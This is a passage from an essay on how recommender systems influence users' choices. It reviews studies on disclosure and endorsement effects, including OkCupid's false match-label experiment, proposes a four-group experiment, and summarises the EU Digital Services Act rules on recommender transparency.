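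Keeping the reason hidden works only if users can't discover it from each other. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, point out that earlier schemes fail even if each user sees only the previous user's choice. In their example, each guest at an inn hears about the previous guest's dinner. Guests can choose a familiar restaurant or a new one that they initially expect to be better. After one bad meal at the new restaurant, the next guest may go to the familiar one, and everyone afterwards copies that choice.

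Their solution has three phases. In the first, the innkeeper gives no advice and watches enough guests to judge the new restaurant if they all eat there. If they all do and mostly enjoy it, the innkeeper tosses a biased coin to decide whether to announce this and recommend the new restaurant from then on. In all other cases, the innkeeper announces a switching phase. Guests whose predecessor ate at the familiar restaurant are advised to try the new one, and guests whose predecessor had a bad meal at the new one are advised to go to the familiar one. Guests have some reason to follow this advice because the innkeeper sometimes announces the switching phase despite knowing that the new restaurant is good. After enough switches in both directions, the innkeeper recommends the better restaurant to everyone. The innkeeper must also make small payments to guests, but the total can be as low as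 the innkeeper likes if there are enough guests.

All three papers assume that users work out these probabilities correctly and that the service wants to help them, but a seller may have other motives. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz (2025) analyses a firm that sometimes recommends its product when the purchase reduces welfare, and finds that banning such recommendations could help or backfire. The "on the fence" message that Komiyama and Noda propose avoids much of this conflict, because telling users that two options look equal doesn't require anyone to take a worse one for the sake of others.

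### Whether people draw the right inference

Real people may not reason like these imaginary guests. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke gave people information from a selected sample and asked them to estimate an average. A substantial share averaged only the information they saw, and for many the missing information didn't come to mind. Subscribers who know that a service shows only its best matches might make the same mistake and treat those films as typical of the catalogue.

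Disclosure also did little to weaken the influence of a default in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), by George Loewenstein and three colleagues. People filled in a hypothetical form about end-of-life care that had a preselected answer. The researchers told them about the default either before they answered or afterwards, when they could revise their choices. People may have kept the default because they still took it as advice, or because they didn't have strong enough views to change it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and only the first is an endorsement effect.

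Changing how a service displays a predicted rating is a milder measure than explaining where the prediction came from. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), raised or lowered a real recommender's predicted ratings for jokes by one star and showed them in seven formats. Each star of change moved participants' own ratings by 0.40 stars when the display was a precise number, by about 0.25 when it was a graphic, and by 0.22 when it could show only two values. The last figure may be low partly because a one-star change doesn't always alter a two-value display.

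Making the prediction vaguer had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for disclosure, since we might expect people who used the prediction as evidence to give a vague one less weight. In a second experiment, the shift per star was 0.35 to 0.39 when participants answered in the same format as the prediction, and 0.25 to 0.28 when the formats differed. Much of the remaining effect might come from trust in the prediction, but these experiments didn't vary what participants knew about how the system made it.

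Advertisers have tested more direct disclosure, with mixed results. In a large field experiment with mobile app advertisements, *Don't take IT Personally* (2016) finds that telling people how the firm had targeted them made the advertisements less effective, and suggests privacy concerns as the reason. *It Is All in the Name* (2016) concludes that personalized advertisements have stronger effects when people are aware of the personalization. It also finds that this awareness attracts attention, which prompts both favourable and unfavourable thoughts. A label can therefore affect what people pick for reasons unrelated to how well the option suits them.

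### Separating the menu from the message

An experiment with four groups could separate these effects. The service would give half the users composed menus and half random ones, and tell half of each group, truthfully, how it had chosen the options. Using the figures from the film example, and assuming that everybody already knows the overall rate of random films, the groups would look like this:

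| | Not told about this menu | Told about this menu |
|---|---|---|
| Composed menu | Believes 75%, truth 80% | Believes 80%, truth 80% |
| Random menu | Believes 75%, truth 30% | Believes 30%, truth 30% |

In the left column, users have the same belief about both menus, so if they pick more from the composed one, they must be seeing for themselves that its films suit them better. In the bottom row, the films are equally good, so any fall in picks after disclosure measures how much trust was raising picks from the random menu. In the top row, disclosure barely changes what users should believe, so a large change in picks would suggest that they were reacting to the notice itself, as the people in the advertising experiment may have done.

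The experiment should let users pick nothing. Otherwise, a pull towards all the offered options equally would cancel out when users choose between them. Both notices should be equally prominent. The experiment should also run long enough for users to learn what the labels mean, and record ratings as well as picks.

The dating site OkCupid ran something similar, but with false labels. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), one of its founders describes telling some pairs with a calculated match of 30% that it was 90%, and the reverse. The table combines figures reported by Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, and Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014). It gives the chance that a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages:

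| | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Calculated match 90% | 16% | Highest of the four |

Giving a poor match a high label added about 0.6 to the log-odds of a conversation. A good match with a false low label had log-odds about 0.5 higher than an accurately labeled poor match. The label therefore mattered about as much as the compatibility OkCupid had calculated, which is strong evidence of an endorsement effect if the samples were large enough. But a high label also made a poor match more likely to get a first message (16.9% of the time instead of 14.2%), so the conversation rates don't compare exactly the same kinds of people. Four messages may also show only that two people gave each other a chance because they trusted the site.

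OkCupid's experiment had no group that saw no match percentage, and its result doesn't show how people would respond to a site that always labelled matches truthfully. OkCupid told users the correct percentages afterwards, but a site that repeatedly showed false percentages would presumably lose some of the trust that the experiment relied on.

Several other studies cover part of the design. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), an app recommended activities that it had actually chosen at random. The ratio of recommended to self-chosen activities was 60% in a cluster of users the study calls guided and 25% in one it calls autonomous. So even a random menu can attract many picks if people think it was made for them, although the study had no random menu labelled as random for comparison. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses ratings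 from Piki, a music app that recorded whether each song came from a personalized recommender or a random draw. These records help with the comparison in the left column.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) randomly assigned people to see options in a random order, an order chosen by a generic version of ChatGPT, or one chosen by a personalized version. Their choices were about equally varied in all three groups. In the MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues, all the films had high predicted ratings. Neither study tests both composed and random menus while giving some people a truthful notice of how the options were chosen and others no notice.

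Adomavicius and colleagues ask in their review whether a recommendation can be useful before someone watches a film without also influencing their rating afterwards. Even a complete experiment would leave that question open, because an honest label might lead people to choose better films and still distort the ratings they later give.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) makes some disclosure compulsory. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The explanation must include at least the most significant criteria for what users see and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ways to order its content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the section where that content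 appears. Small firms are exempt. A film service that streams only titles it has licensed probably falls outside the article too, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publicly distributes information at its users' request.

Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's interests or behaviour. That option doesn't have to be the default.

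A description in the terms and conditions is unlikely to change what people infer from a menu. If the subscriber reads that a video platform ranks by viewing history and popularity, she still doesn't know how often its selections suit people like her, or whether chance put a particular video on her screen. Her estimate, if she had one, should stay near 75%. The Act is stricter about advertisements. Article 26 requires platforms to give users easy access, from the advertisement itself, to the main parameters that determined who sees it. A similar rule for recommendations would be closer to the labels in the film example, and might also provoke the reaction that made targeted advertisements less effective.

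The option without profiling could do more, because a user who selects it knows that the platform hasn't fitted the menu to her profile. It also removes one source of choice set confounding. But such a menu isn't random. A list of the most popular videos still depends on earlier picks, and people can reasonably take popularity as a recommendation. The people who switch to it may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they distrust the platform, so comparing picks from the two menus would mix the effect of the menu with differences between the users. A platform could instead prompt a random sample of users to try the option, then compare everyone it prompted with everyone it didn't, whether or not they switched.
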